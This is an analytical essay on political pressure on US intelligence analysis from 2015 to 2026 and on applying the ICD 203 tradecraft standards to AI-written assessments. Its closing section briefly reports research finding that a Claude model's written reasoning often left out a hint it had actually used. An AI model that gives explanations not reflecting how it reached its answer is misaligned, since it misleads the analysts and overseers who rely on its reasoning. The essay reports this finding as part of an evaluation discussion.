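In 2015, analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that senior intelligence officers were changing assessments to make the campaign against Islamic State look more successful than it was. An inspector general investigates misconduct within a department and, unlike an ombudsman, has legal powers to obtain records and testimony.

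The complaints had wide support. The Intercept (2024) describes a study that cites a 2015 survey at the command, in which over 65 percent of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis despite the evidence. The figure includes editorial disagreements and conflicts with an existing analytic line, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the analysts experienced political pressure. In August 2016 a task force of House Republicans concluded that the command's intelligence had been consistently more positive than events justified.

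The inspector general interviewed about 120 witnesses and reported in early 2017. He did not substantiate the most serious charge, that the command's intelligence leaders had falsified intelligence, and he found no systematic distortion. But he found that many analysts believed intelligence was being distorted, and he criticized the leaders for poor communication and a confusing editing process.

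An inspector general's powers protect the accused as well as the accuser. The inquiry at Central Command examined the charges against the officers thoroughly and found largely in their favor, while Grenell got neither a thorough examination nor such a finding. An inspector general might also have identified who wrote the March 2020 talking points. But the Central Command inquiry took about a year and a half, whereas Zulauf finished ten weeks after the senators' letter. The formal inquiry also had trouble with the kind of slant Pillar describes, because it can look like ordinary editing even to investigators who read every email.

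In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that officials there had delayed a paper about Russia and the 2020 election. Zulauf had examined much the same problem, and Defense One saw the delay as part of the same pattern. This finding, too, came long after the election.

### Trust or power

The case for an informal office is that most disputes between analysts and managers do not need an investigation. When a manager changes a paper for a good reason but does not explain it, the analyst may assume that the reason is political. Zulauf found a good deal of this in 2020. A senior officer whom both sides trust can ask the manager for the reason and explain it to the analyst, which may settle the dispute. Managers would say less to someone who could later use their words in a disciplinary case. Zulauf also thought that junior analysts needed an experienced colleague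 to approach senior leaders on their behalf.

Curlee accepts that analysts need such a channel but objects that the ombuds reports up a chain that may be the source of the pressure. She therefore calls the office "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She wants Congress to give the ombuds the protections of an inspector general and a direct reporting line to the oversight committees, and to require advance written notice before the ombuds can be removed. She also wants the ombuds to review any removal of the NIC's chair or of a national intelligence officer and report to the committees.

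Zulauf's experience doesn't count against Curlee's proposal, even though he accused his own boss and his report came out intact. His inquiry succeeded partly because he had the line to Congress that she wants to make permanent. The senators had asked for the report in writing and were waiting for it, so Ratcliffe could hardly have buried it unnoticed. Zulauf was also senior and ready to lose his job. The procedure in ICD 203 guarantees neither a request from Congress nor an ombuds willing to take that risk.

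The CIA's ombudsman already has something like it. In December 2020 Congress put that office into law, under the heading *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* in the U.S. Code. The ombudsman must write down a determination and recommend a remedy for each complaint, and must monitor subjects with a high risk of politicization to make sure that any change in the agency's judgment comes from proper tradecraft. The ombudsman also sends the intelligence committees staff survey results and the number and outcome of complaints every year, and a list of the monitored subjects every quarter. Curlee's criticism therefore applies more to the ODNI ombuds than to the CIA's. But the CIA's director still chooses the ombudsman, who must be a current or former senior officer of the agency.

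| | ODNI ombuds | CIA ombudsman | Inspector general of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The DNI | The CIA director | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Regular reports to Congress | Through the DNI | Yes, yearly and quarterly | Yes |
| Protection against removal | None in ICD 203 | None in the 2020 law | The president must give Congress notice and reasons |

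An inspector general's protections are weaker than they look. In April 2020 President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint against Trump. Trump gave the 30 days' notice that the law required but put Atkinson on leave immediately. In January 2025 he dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Curlee herself doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law.

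Curlee's proposals differ in how much they would weaken the ombuds's informal role. With notice before removal, analysts could still get confidential advice. A line to Congress need not compromise that confidentiality, if the ombuds reports totals and patterns without names, as the CIA's ombudsman can. Giving the ombuds an inspector general's investigative powers, which she does not clearly ask for, would do more harm, because managers would then have reason to treat every conversation as evidence. It would be simpler to leave those powers with the inspector general and let the ombuds refer the worst cases there.

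### What outsiders can see since 2025

There seem to be no public figures on how many complaints the ombudsmen receive, or on how many analysts know the office exists. A law of December 2022 required the DNI to tell Congress the number and themes of incidents reported to the ombudsmen, but the U.S. Code did not require publication. The office is therefore hard to judge. In ODNI's 2022 survey, 18 percent of respondents reported distortion or suppression. Outsiders cannot tell whether most of them went to an ombudsman, which would mean that the system was busy and analysts trusted it, or hardly any did, which would mean that it was missing nearly all the cases.

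The CIA's ombudsman was still running the annual survey in 2026. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a July article in The Atlantic by Shane Harris, who learned of the results from several people familiar with them. He reported that the number of employees who worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump's return to office. According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), respondents were particularly troubled that DNI Gabbard had revoked the security clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials.

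Harris's sources gave no response rate, and the survey was voluntary. Worried employees may have been more eager to answer it, or more afraid to. The rise is still informative if the same sort of people answer each year, but outsiders can't check that either.

Leaders have meanwhile judged objectivity through other channels. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, identified the 19 papers that the CIA (2026) retracted or revised in February. According to an ODNI fact sheet, Gabbard's own team decided that a draft of the 2025 Global Trends report, a long-range forecast, violated tradecraft standards and served a political agenda. An ombudsman should examine changes like these, and the CIA's ombudsman has a legal duty to watch for them. If he examined these, or if the ODNI ombuds looked into the firing of the acting head of the NIC, the findings are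 not public.

The people around the two offices have also changed. Ratcliffe, whom Zulauf once accused of breaking the law, has run the CIA since January 2025, so he now appoints its ombudsman. At ODNI, an acting director removed about 50 staff within days in June 2026 and pushed out a deputy director (DiMolfetta 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*), which could discourage an ombuds there from challenging the leadership.

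Democrats in Congress are preparing investigations into how the Trump administration has handled the intelligence agencies. Representative Jim Himes told Reuters that analysts were hesitant to write on topics they thought might be controversial (*US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, The Jerusalem Post). An ombudsman can compare a draft with the published version and ask who changed it, but if an analyst decides not to write the paper, there is no draft to compare and probably no complaint.

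## When leaders reject an assessment, 2017–2026

President Donald Trump has publicly rejected two major assessments, one on Russian interference in the 2016 election and one on the Venezuelan government's ties to a criminal gang. Investigators and journalists later obtained internal emails about both papers, so outsiders can see fairly well how the safeguards worked.

### Russia and the 2016 election

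On December 6, 2016, President Obama told James Clapper, then the DNI, to report everything the agencies knew about Russian interference in the election, and to finish before Obama left office in January. A declassified version of the report came out on January 6, 2017. The agencies judged with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he had "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this second judgment, but the National Security Agency (NSA) had only moderate confidence, and the report recorded the difference.

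The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* reviews the paper favorably. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman released the report together in April 2020, as Senator Mark Warner's office announced in *Senate Intel Releases New Report on Intel Community Assessment of Russian Interference* (2020). The analysts told the committee that they had been free to object and had felt no political pressure to reach particular conclusions. Obama had also asked for recommendations on how to respond to future interference. The agencies kept to Sherman Kent's division of labor and deliberately left these out, because analysts do not make policy.

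In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, by then the CIA's director, asked the agency's analysts to review the paper again. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) is much more critical of how the agencies produced the paper. The drafters had less than a week to write it and less than two days to coordinate it. Most people from the other agencies first saw the text and the most sensitive reports at or just before the only coordination meeting, on December 19. One business day before the meeting, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, had told his staff that the heads of the agencies already had a "strong consensus". The drafters said they had not felt pressured toward a conclusion, but the reviewers thought Brennan's message could have stifled debate.

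The agency heads also excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's INR, the only dissenter on Iraq's nuclear program. The NIC, which normally runs such assessments, received the final draft only hours before publication.

The reviewers mainly criticized the judgment that Putin had aspired to help Trump. The judgment depended heavily on one secret CIA report, and a senior operations officer said of a key clause in it that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and concluded that the drafters had probably read the clause correctly. But the reviewers thought one report could not justify high confidence, and that NSA's moderate confidence fitted ICD 203 better. The drafters had also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, including part of a report they had cited for another point.

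The FBI then insisted on adding the Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia that a former intelligence officer had collected. On December 29 the CIA's head of analysis warned Brennan that using it in any form risked "the credibility of the entire paper". Brennan wrote that the dossier deserved inclusion, and the agency heads put a two-page summary of it in an annex.

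| | Senate committee, 2020 | CIA reviewers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Tight, but the tradecraft was still proper | Too tight for proper review, with no clear need for the rush |
| Split over confidence | Justified and properly presented | Moderate confidence was the better choice |
| Steele dossier | Not used in the body or to support any judgment | Cited in the body as support for the "aspired" judgment |
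| Overall | No significant tradecraft problems | Mostly robust, but seriously flawed on one judgment |

The two accounts of the dossier are hard to reconcile. Both could be literally true if the main text cited the annex without repeating its contents. But the CIA's reviewers say the reference was the fourth item in a list of supporting evidence, where a reader would naturally take it as support, whatever the annex's disclaimer said.

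The reviewers worked for Ratcliffe, who had reason to welcome a harsh verdict. They still told him that the sourcing and statements of confidence were more rigorous than in most assessments, that the assessment was defensible overall, and that its flaws did not point to a wider problem. This restraint makes their criticisms more believable. According to Curlee, Ratcliffe nevertheless denounced the assessment in the press as corrupt. Brennan became the subject of a criminal referral, and the FBI interviewed him.

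ICD 203 helped ensure that readers learned of NSA's doubts and helped later reviewers identify exactly what had gone wrong, although it did not stop Brennan from overruling his own experts on the dossier. The reviewers could also draw on the objectors' emails. In one, sent on December 30, the two heads of the CIA's Russia center asked Brennan to drop the "aspired" judgment because it was weak and unnecessary, and predicted that it would invite "a line of very politicized inquiry", but Brennan kept it. The CIA could have learned from the episode much sooner. Its analysts routinely study their own controversial papers, but officers said that this one had seemed too politically sensitive in 2017.

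### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua

Curlee was on the National Security Council staff in January 2025, when Trump returned to office. Within days she passed the NIC a question from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, about whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, to invade the United States. The question's wording closely followed the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the government deport citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it.

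On February 26 the NIC answered no. On March 15 Trump declared the opposite in a proclamation invoking the act, and his administration sent several planeloads of accused gang members to a prison in El Salvador. Savage, Barnes and Haberman of The New York Times report that the Justice Department opened a leak investigation the day after their newspaper revealed the memo on March 20. They also report that on March 24 Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, emailed Michael Collins, the NIC's acting chair, and others that they needed to "rethink" the assessment.

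The timing fits Rovner's account well. Trump ignored the memo at first. The pressure began after he had committed himself in public and the disagreement had become known, by which time opponents could use the memo against him.

In the March email, Joe Kent asked for a new assessment that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that flooding the United States with gang members was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" their operations, which came close to conceding the point in dispute. On April 3 he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS". He also wanted more about President Biden's border policy and a version that officials could declassify and give to Miller's team. He added that some people might see this as political, "but it's not".

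*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also considers an innocent explanation. Over a month had passed since the first memo, federal agents had interviewed more detained migrants, and policymakers may always ask analysts to consider new information. But the FBI had already partly dissented from the February memo based on such interviews, and in the emails the Times quotes, Joe Kent appeals to common sense and politics, not to new reporting. The April 3 email is especially hard to explain innocently, because protecting the president from criticism is not a valid reason to change an analytic judgment.

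The second memo, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated April 7, kept the main judgment that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. It said that Venezuelan leaders probably sometimes tolerated the gang and that some officials might work with it for money. It also said that the gang's small, loosely organized cells were highly unlikely to be coordinating large-scale migrant smuggling. In 2023 the government had cleared the gang out of the prison where it was based, but the gang's leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials.

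The analysts also pointed out that if the government were directing the gang, the agencies would expect to pick up messages and payments, and they had found none. Casey's maxim about absence of evidence therefore hardly applies here.

The FBI agreed with the main judgment but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them to destabilize other countries, including the United States. The FBI had made a similar argument in its own January memo, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S*. Most other agencies did not find the claim credible. The detained migrants behind the FBI's reporting had a motive to say what their captors wanted to hear. The NIC printed the FBI's view, spent half a page explaining how analysts had weighed the law enforcement sources, and listed developments that could change their minds.

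Curlee and Feinberg (2026) write in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Collins refused to rethink the assessment, but Savage and his colleagues report that he agreed to produce a new paper and accepted some of Joe Kent's edits. Collins compromised on wording and kept the conclusion, unlike George Carver, who gave up the number that mattered when he compromised in Saigon in 1967. Joe Kent was reportedly happy with the new paper and ordered it declassified. ODNI released the paper, which still contradicted the president, on May 5 in response to a public records request.

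Eight days later Gabbard fired Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. Her office said they had opposed Trump, but AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025) reports that it gave no examples. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that her officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined the president's agenda. If those complaints exist, an inspector general could have investigated them before the firings. No such inquiry is public. The intelligence agencies' current inspector general, Christopher Fox, took office that October after working as an adviser to the DNI, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page.

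The standards protected the text better than the people who wrote it. To get a different answer, a director would have had to overrule a documented argument that most of the agencies supported, and it was much easier to remove the people responsible for it. Gabbard also moved the NIC from CIA headquarters to her own, which her office said was meant to prevent politicization. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, by a former manager of CIA analysts, a new group would also review sensitive papers before the agencies coordinated them. The NIC already worked for the DNI, but its staff were now physically closer to the director and had another layer of supervision.

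### The administration's case

The administration says it is removing politicization. At a Cabinet meeting in April 2025, Ratcliffe said he was restructuring the CIA to eliminate the politicization that "bad actors in the past" had brought in. Gabbard set up a Director's Initiatives Group with a similar purpose. Some evidence supports their view. In 2016 an Obama appointee overrode his own experts to put unsubstantiated material about the next president into an official assessment. Zulauf reported in 2021 that some analysts had been reluctant to see their work on China support Trump's policies.

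John Gentry, the critic of the analytic standards, argues more broadly that earlier administrations embedded ideology in the agencies, so the slant now comes from the staff and their culture without anyone needing to order it. If he is right, Sherman Kent's rule is little help, and a new director would have good reason to change how the agencies hire and promote people.

Gentry's argument can't show that any particular paper is slanted. That requires examining the paper's evidence and drafting, as Ratcliffe's reviewers did with the 2017 assessment. Gabbard's office instead mostly questioned the loyalties of the analysts who wrote the Venezuela memo. The memo is also an awkward example for Gentry because it included the dissent closest to the president's view and incorporated edits from his appointee.

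Ratcliffe's reviewers warned, based on what happened in 2016, that "excessive involvement of agency heads" can intimidate analysts and undermine their integrity. The warning applies to Ratcliffe's own side too. Gabbard had fired Collins about six weeks before the reviewers wrote it.

### Clearances, withdrawn papers and raw reports

Trump began his second term by revoking the security clearances of about 50 former intelligence officers who had spoken publicly about Russian election interference. In August 2025 Gabbard revoked 37 more, including those of an undercover officer and a highly respected specialist on Russia, accusing the group of politicizing or weaponizing intelligence. Many officers need a clearance for the jobs they take after leaving government, so a revocation can end their careers. Kent's kind of separation does not protect them from this. Curlee writes that the administration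 also fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that year, whose assessments of bomb damage in Iran had contradicted the president.

The 19 papers that the CIA retracted or revised in February 2026 dealt with subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, violence against LGBT people, and women's reproductive health. A director may reasonably decide that his analysts should spend less time on such topics, but that is a decision about priorities. Ratcliffe instead cited objectivity and, according to Curlee, offered no evidence. By contrast, his reviewers published eight pages on the faults of the 2017 assessment and did not retract it.

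Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Trump temporarily replaced her with Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience. Curlee and Feinberg report that Pulte dismissed at least 21 of the NIC's career staff and fired the head of the office that oversees both the NIC and the President's Daily Brief. The ODNI ombuds also reports to that office. On July 28 Pulte announced a fifth round of terminations, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*.

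The vote was on Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who has been DNI since August 3. Clayton has reversed some of what his predecessors did. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) relays a New York Times report that he disbanded Gabbard's declassification team. He also canceled a plan to turn the office used by the official in charge of the president's brief into a private dining room. By November he was asking some staff to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). So far he has focused on people who had been on loan from other agencies, which may help the NIC, since it borrows many of its analysts. But he could reverse Pulte's cuts only because the law leaves such decisions to the DNI, so the next director could make the same cuts again.

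The White House has also bypassed the analysts. On July 16, 2026, Trump gave a televised address alleging that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and released a large set of declassified reports to support the allegation. His claim contradicted the main judgment of the agencies' 2021 assessment. The release included a three-page CIA note asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had decided in 2018 to defeat Trump. Curlee points out that the note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. A more cautious CIA note on Venezuela in the same release, written by the agency's analysts, had all of these.

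This did not require changing the 2021 assessment. ICD 203 covers finished analysis, so it does not stop a president from publishing raw reports and drawing his own conclusions. The directive was still useful, because the agencies had already published their judgment with the dissent attached, and readers could compare it with the note. They could also see from the details missing from the note that it was not a normal assessment.

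In 2025 the CIA stopped writing assessments jointly with the NIC because of tensions with Gabbard's office, as Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. The NIC therefore produced fewer papers that combined the agencies' views, including papers on Iran. An intelligence official told the reporters that the CIA had resumed work on some joint papers in recent months. Joint writing helps keep assessments objective because agencies have to read each other's evidence and record their disagreements. A policymaker who receives separate papers can more easily pick the one he likes.

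### What analysts may have stopped writing

Several former officials think the firings have taught analysts to keep quiet. Curlee believes this silence is why the White House seemed surprised during the war with Iran that Tehran was willing to close the Strait of Hormuz. She may be right, but she does not identify a warning that analysts suppressed or never wrote, and officials also ignore warnings they receive.

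The survey evidence is more direct, though outsiders have seen little of it. The Atlantic's account of the CIA's 2026 survey described growing worry about political influence. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has read a separate, legally required survey of the intelligence workforce. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that in 2025 the staff had begun to "feel very real political pressure". He gave no figures, and he is a political opponent of the administration, but the two surveys are consistent. Himes is trying to get other internal reporting declassified.

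Analysts can feel worried or pressured without censoring themselves, and a survey cannot show which papers they avoided. When Himes becomes chairman in January 2027, he plans to investigate retaliatory firings and whether analysts censored themselves to avoid retaliation. The former manager writing in Just Security suggests looking at recorded dissents. If analysts stop recording them even though they disagree as much as before, they have probably become afraid to do so. Investigators could count the dissents in joint papers before and after 2025, allowing for the drop in the number of such papers, and then ask analysts about the subjects on which dissents disappeared.

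### Proposed laws

Curlee and the Senate committee both want to put the analytic standards into statute. That alone would have made little difference in either case. The Venezuela memo already largely met the standards, and the people who wrote it lost their jobs anyway. The 2017 assessment fell short on one judgment because an agency head overruled his experts, and the committee's bill sets no penalty for that.

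A record of who changed what would help more. The Just Security article proposes that agencies preserve the earlier wording of major assessments and disclose significant changes that political appointees and their staff make in the final stage of review. Curlee's rule on recalled and revised papers has a similar aim. Such disclosure would have informed Congress of Brennan's decision on the dossier and Joe Kent's edits without waiting for a new director or a leak. It might appeal to both parties, since it would have exposed an Obama appointee in one case and a Trump appointee in the other. But officials could evade the requirement by giving instructions orally or intervening before a draft exists, and honest editors might hesitate to improve a paper if every change could end up before a committee.

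Curlee would also require written notice to Congress when a DNI removes the NIC's chair or a national intelligence officer. The director would have to give reasons but could still fire the official, and the requirement would not cover the rest of the NIC's career staff. For declassified documents, she proposes that the government at least state which office produced them and when. This modest requirement would leave the president free to release what he likes, but the CIA note on China would not have met it.

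Curlee's proposal on clearances is more ambitious. Whistleblowers can already appeal a revocation to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its findings. She would make those findings binding and ban mass revocations against former officials. Of all these proposals, this one would do the most to protect individual analysts, but it would also be the most open to challenge in court, because presidents claim constitutional authority to decide who may see classified information.

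Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto any of these laws, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. The House committee can call witnesses and ask for the drafts without his signature.

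## Applying the analytic standards to AI-written assessments, 2020–2026

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed in a speech on April 9, 2026 that the agency had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report in 2025. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), nobody at the agency took part in writing it. Defense One's longer article, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, mentions only that the agency used AI to generate it. Neither article identifies the report's subject or makes clear whether it was a finished assessment or a summary of raw reporting. Of the two, ICD 203 covers only finished assessments.

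### What the agencies use and what they tell readers

Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" for the CIA's analysts. These assistants will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the tradecraft standards, and GovExec (2026) reports that humans will stay in the process. According to Semafor, the assistants will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said the assistants would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment, and it is hard to see how a system could draft them without doing some of the thinking.

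The CIA's director wants the agency to move quickly on AI. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said in June that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and correct course as it went, but that only people can decide which path to follow.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and drone imagery, had already gone further. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* describes products that the agency makes entirely by machine and sends to the most senior officials. Each has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a grid that shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Imagery is a comparatively easy place to start because a doubtful reader can have someone look at the picture again, which is not possible with a foreign leader's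 intentions.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the other agencies to label AI's work too. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. Officers remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject a system's findings. The directive's policy rules do not require anyone to review an AI-written paper before it goes out. Agencies must also design their AI, "when relevant", so that officers can meet the standards in ICD 203. Officers are still responsible for meeting those standards, and the directive does not explain how to tell whether an AI draft meets them.

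Federal News Network reports that ODNI signed a narrower standard in December 2024, on citing public and commercial information, and MeriTalk adds that it covers how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services. The standard does not settle four larger questions that Ellis had raised, which The Cipher Brief listed in June 2026: how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to distinguish a machine's synthesis from human judgment, and which standards should govern AI content in finished papers. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks for research on how to verify that a large language model, the kind of AI system that writes text, complies with ICD 203.

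### A scorecard for AI systems

The most direct attempt to apply ICD 203 to AI predates these rules. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), Blasch, Sung and Nguyen rewrote each of the nine tradecraft standards as a test of an AI system. The three worked for the Air Force's research office, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. They adapted the form that DHS uses to grade human analysts, so a rater gives the system 0 to 3 points on each standard.

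On the sourcing row, a rater judges how well the system identifies the sources and methods behind its results. In one of the paper's examples, WATCHMAN, a tool for searching and analyzing large collections of documents, scored 3 because it supplied information on credibility and relevance and drew on more than 30 sources, from manuals to social media. A high score thus means that a user can find out about the sources, whereas an analyst writing a paper must also explain how good they are for the particular judgment she is making.

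The row on alternatives covers how well the system identifies and assesses other plausible results. A tool that matches chat messages to objects in video got 0 because it offered no alternatives, although the authors thought it good enough for users working in real time. WATCHMAN got 3 because it provides its "top 20 assessments". But ICD 203 calls for a systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses, and the list could contain 20 versions of the same explanation. The authors describe their scores as notional, so they illustrate how the table works and shouldn't be read as measurements of the tools' quality.

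In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues tested the scorecard with people who do this kind of work. They built two tools, each with one version designed to score well and one designed to score badly. With the first tool, 146 airport security officers saw the AI's recommendation and then decided whether two photographs showed the same person. With the second, READIT, 23 DHS intelligence analysts had about an hour to search summaries of news stories and other documents for the cause of a terrorist threat to an invented city. The analysts then wrote 250 words on their findings, and four researchers compared these reports with the correct answer.

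| Average result | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' scorecard total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Officers' trust in the tool (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Officers' correct decisions | 77% | 75% |
| Analysts' scorecard total (9–36) | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Analysts' trust in the tool (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Quality of the analysts' reports | 2.8 | 3.3 |

People who rated a tool highly on the scorecard also tended to trust it, but they did not do significantly better work with it. The analysts with the high-scoring version wrote slightly worse reports, though with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether the trust was deserved. The face-matching program was right more than 95 percent of the time on easy pairs and only about 60 percent on hard ones, so an officer who trusted it equally on both would have made mistakes.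 Two of the scorecard's creators were among the authors, which makes the disappointing result more believable.

A system can also earn a good score on READIT without meeting the standard. On the alternatives row, the analysts gave the high-scoring version 2.9 out of 4 and the other version 1.25, the largest gap on any of the nine rows. The high-scoring version's feature for this row let users re-sort a chart of topics by similarity instead of alphabetically, which does not provide a rival explanation of a terrorist plot.

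*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, proposes that designers set a target rating for each row of the scorecard before they build a tool. This gives engineers a more concrete goal than a general instruction to make AI trustworthy, but it also encourages them to add whatever features raise the ratings. The paper acknowledges that designs based on the scorecard do not guarantee better results.

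READIT sorted and summarized documents and left the conclusions to its users. An AI analyst, a system that drafts or produces assessments, writes the conclusions itself, so an agency would have to examine those assessments as well as the system's features.

### Who owns the analysis

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) takes up that problem for two of the nine standards: separating information from assumptions and judgments, and analyzing alternatives. McMahon, a government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, chose these two because both could be tested simply. He imagines an AI tool summarizing a surveillance team's report on a suspected spy. The tool should report that the suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. If it writes that he drove "evasively", it has added a judgment, and should label it as one and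 cite a source on what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its findings.

McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do all this, but he proposes an experiment rather than reporting one. ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology, and he also wants ODNI to amend it to make clear that the human analyst owns the analysis.

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff (2026) gives reasons to think ownership will be difficult in practice. A system that frames the question and suggests the hypotheses has influenced the analyst before she judges anything. Pfaff calls such a system a "co-author of analytic reasoning" and expects the analyst to become an arbiter of its work, who may accept a draft uncritically when short of time. Pfaff recommends marking which contributions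 came from AI, describing the prompts behind them and keeping audit logs.

Making someone responsible for work does not ensure that she checks it. Salehi and colleagues recall that during the Iraq war the Patriot missile system mistook allied jets for enemy aircraft. Its operators had the authority to refuse the recommended attack but approved it, killing American and British pilots. An analyst who approves a well-written draft on a subject she has not studied is in a similar position, but she is less likely to find out if the draft was wrong.

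### How the nine standards carry over

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of published research, found no study in which a language model fully met the requirements for verified intelligence. Those requirements are that every claim has a traceable source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst checks the result. Published tests lag behind the newest models, so the review does not show that those models would fail, but it leaves agencies with little outside evidence to rely on.

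| Tradecraft standard | For an AI analyst |
|---|---|
| Sources | Needs a new test of whether the judgment depends on the documents cited |
| Uncertainty | The rules on wording carry over; the probabilities need a new test |
| Information, assumptions and judgments | The system can add the labels without drawing the distinctions |
| Alternatives | Easy to meet in form only |
| Relevance | Carries over |
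| Argument | Carries over for the text, but not as an account of how the system reached its answer |
| Changes of judgment | Carries over, but needs a new rule for changes of model |
| Accuracy | Carries over, and is easier to measure |
| Visuals | Carries over |

**Sources.** Suppose an AI analyst writes the assessment of Marenia and the Dockers, the invented country and gang. It judges that the gang's members are bribing local officials, and cites two reports of payments. A reader can check that the reports exist and describe bribes, but not that they led to the judgment. The AI may have based the judgment on an idea from its training data, that gangs usually bribe officials to get out of a country, and only then found two reports that supported it.

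Human analysts sometimes do the same. With an AI analyst, however, an agency can test whether the two reports affected the judgment by running the system again without them, or with versions that say the officials refused the money. If the judgment and the confidence stay the same, the citations were not supporting them. Testers would have to remove all the reports that support a point at once, since removing one of several should change little. An agency cannot run this test on a human analyst, because she cannot forget a report she has read. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable, but a record of which documents went in does not show which ones affected the judgment.

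**Uncertainty.** A program can easily enforce the approved probability terms and the ban on putting likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Checking whether the system's probabilities are well calibrated is harder. In the airport experiment, the better version of the face-matching tool displayed a certainty score for each pair of photographs, and the officers rated that version higher on the uncertainty standard. The designers had calculated the score from how far apart the two images were, assuming a bell curve. Evaluators can therefore credit a tool for a precise-looking percentage before anyone has compared it with the tool's actual record.

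An AI analyst should also admit when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures the share of a model's failures on factual questions in which it guessed instead of declining to answer. This share varies widely among leading models, so an agency's choice of model could greatly affect how often gaps in the evidence go unreported. But a system that never guessed because it declined every hard question would break the rule in ICD 203 against avoiding difficult judgments. A more useful test would mix questions that can be answered from the files with questions that cannot, and count both unsupported guesses and unnecessary refusals.

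**Argument and assumptions.** ICD 203 requires the written reasoning to be clear and logical. For AI systems, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed a stricter principle, which Blasch and colleagues and McMahon both cite, that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced the output. Language models often fail to meet it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

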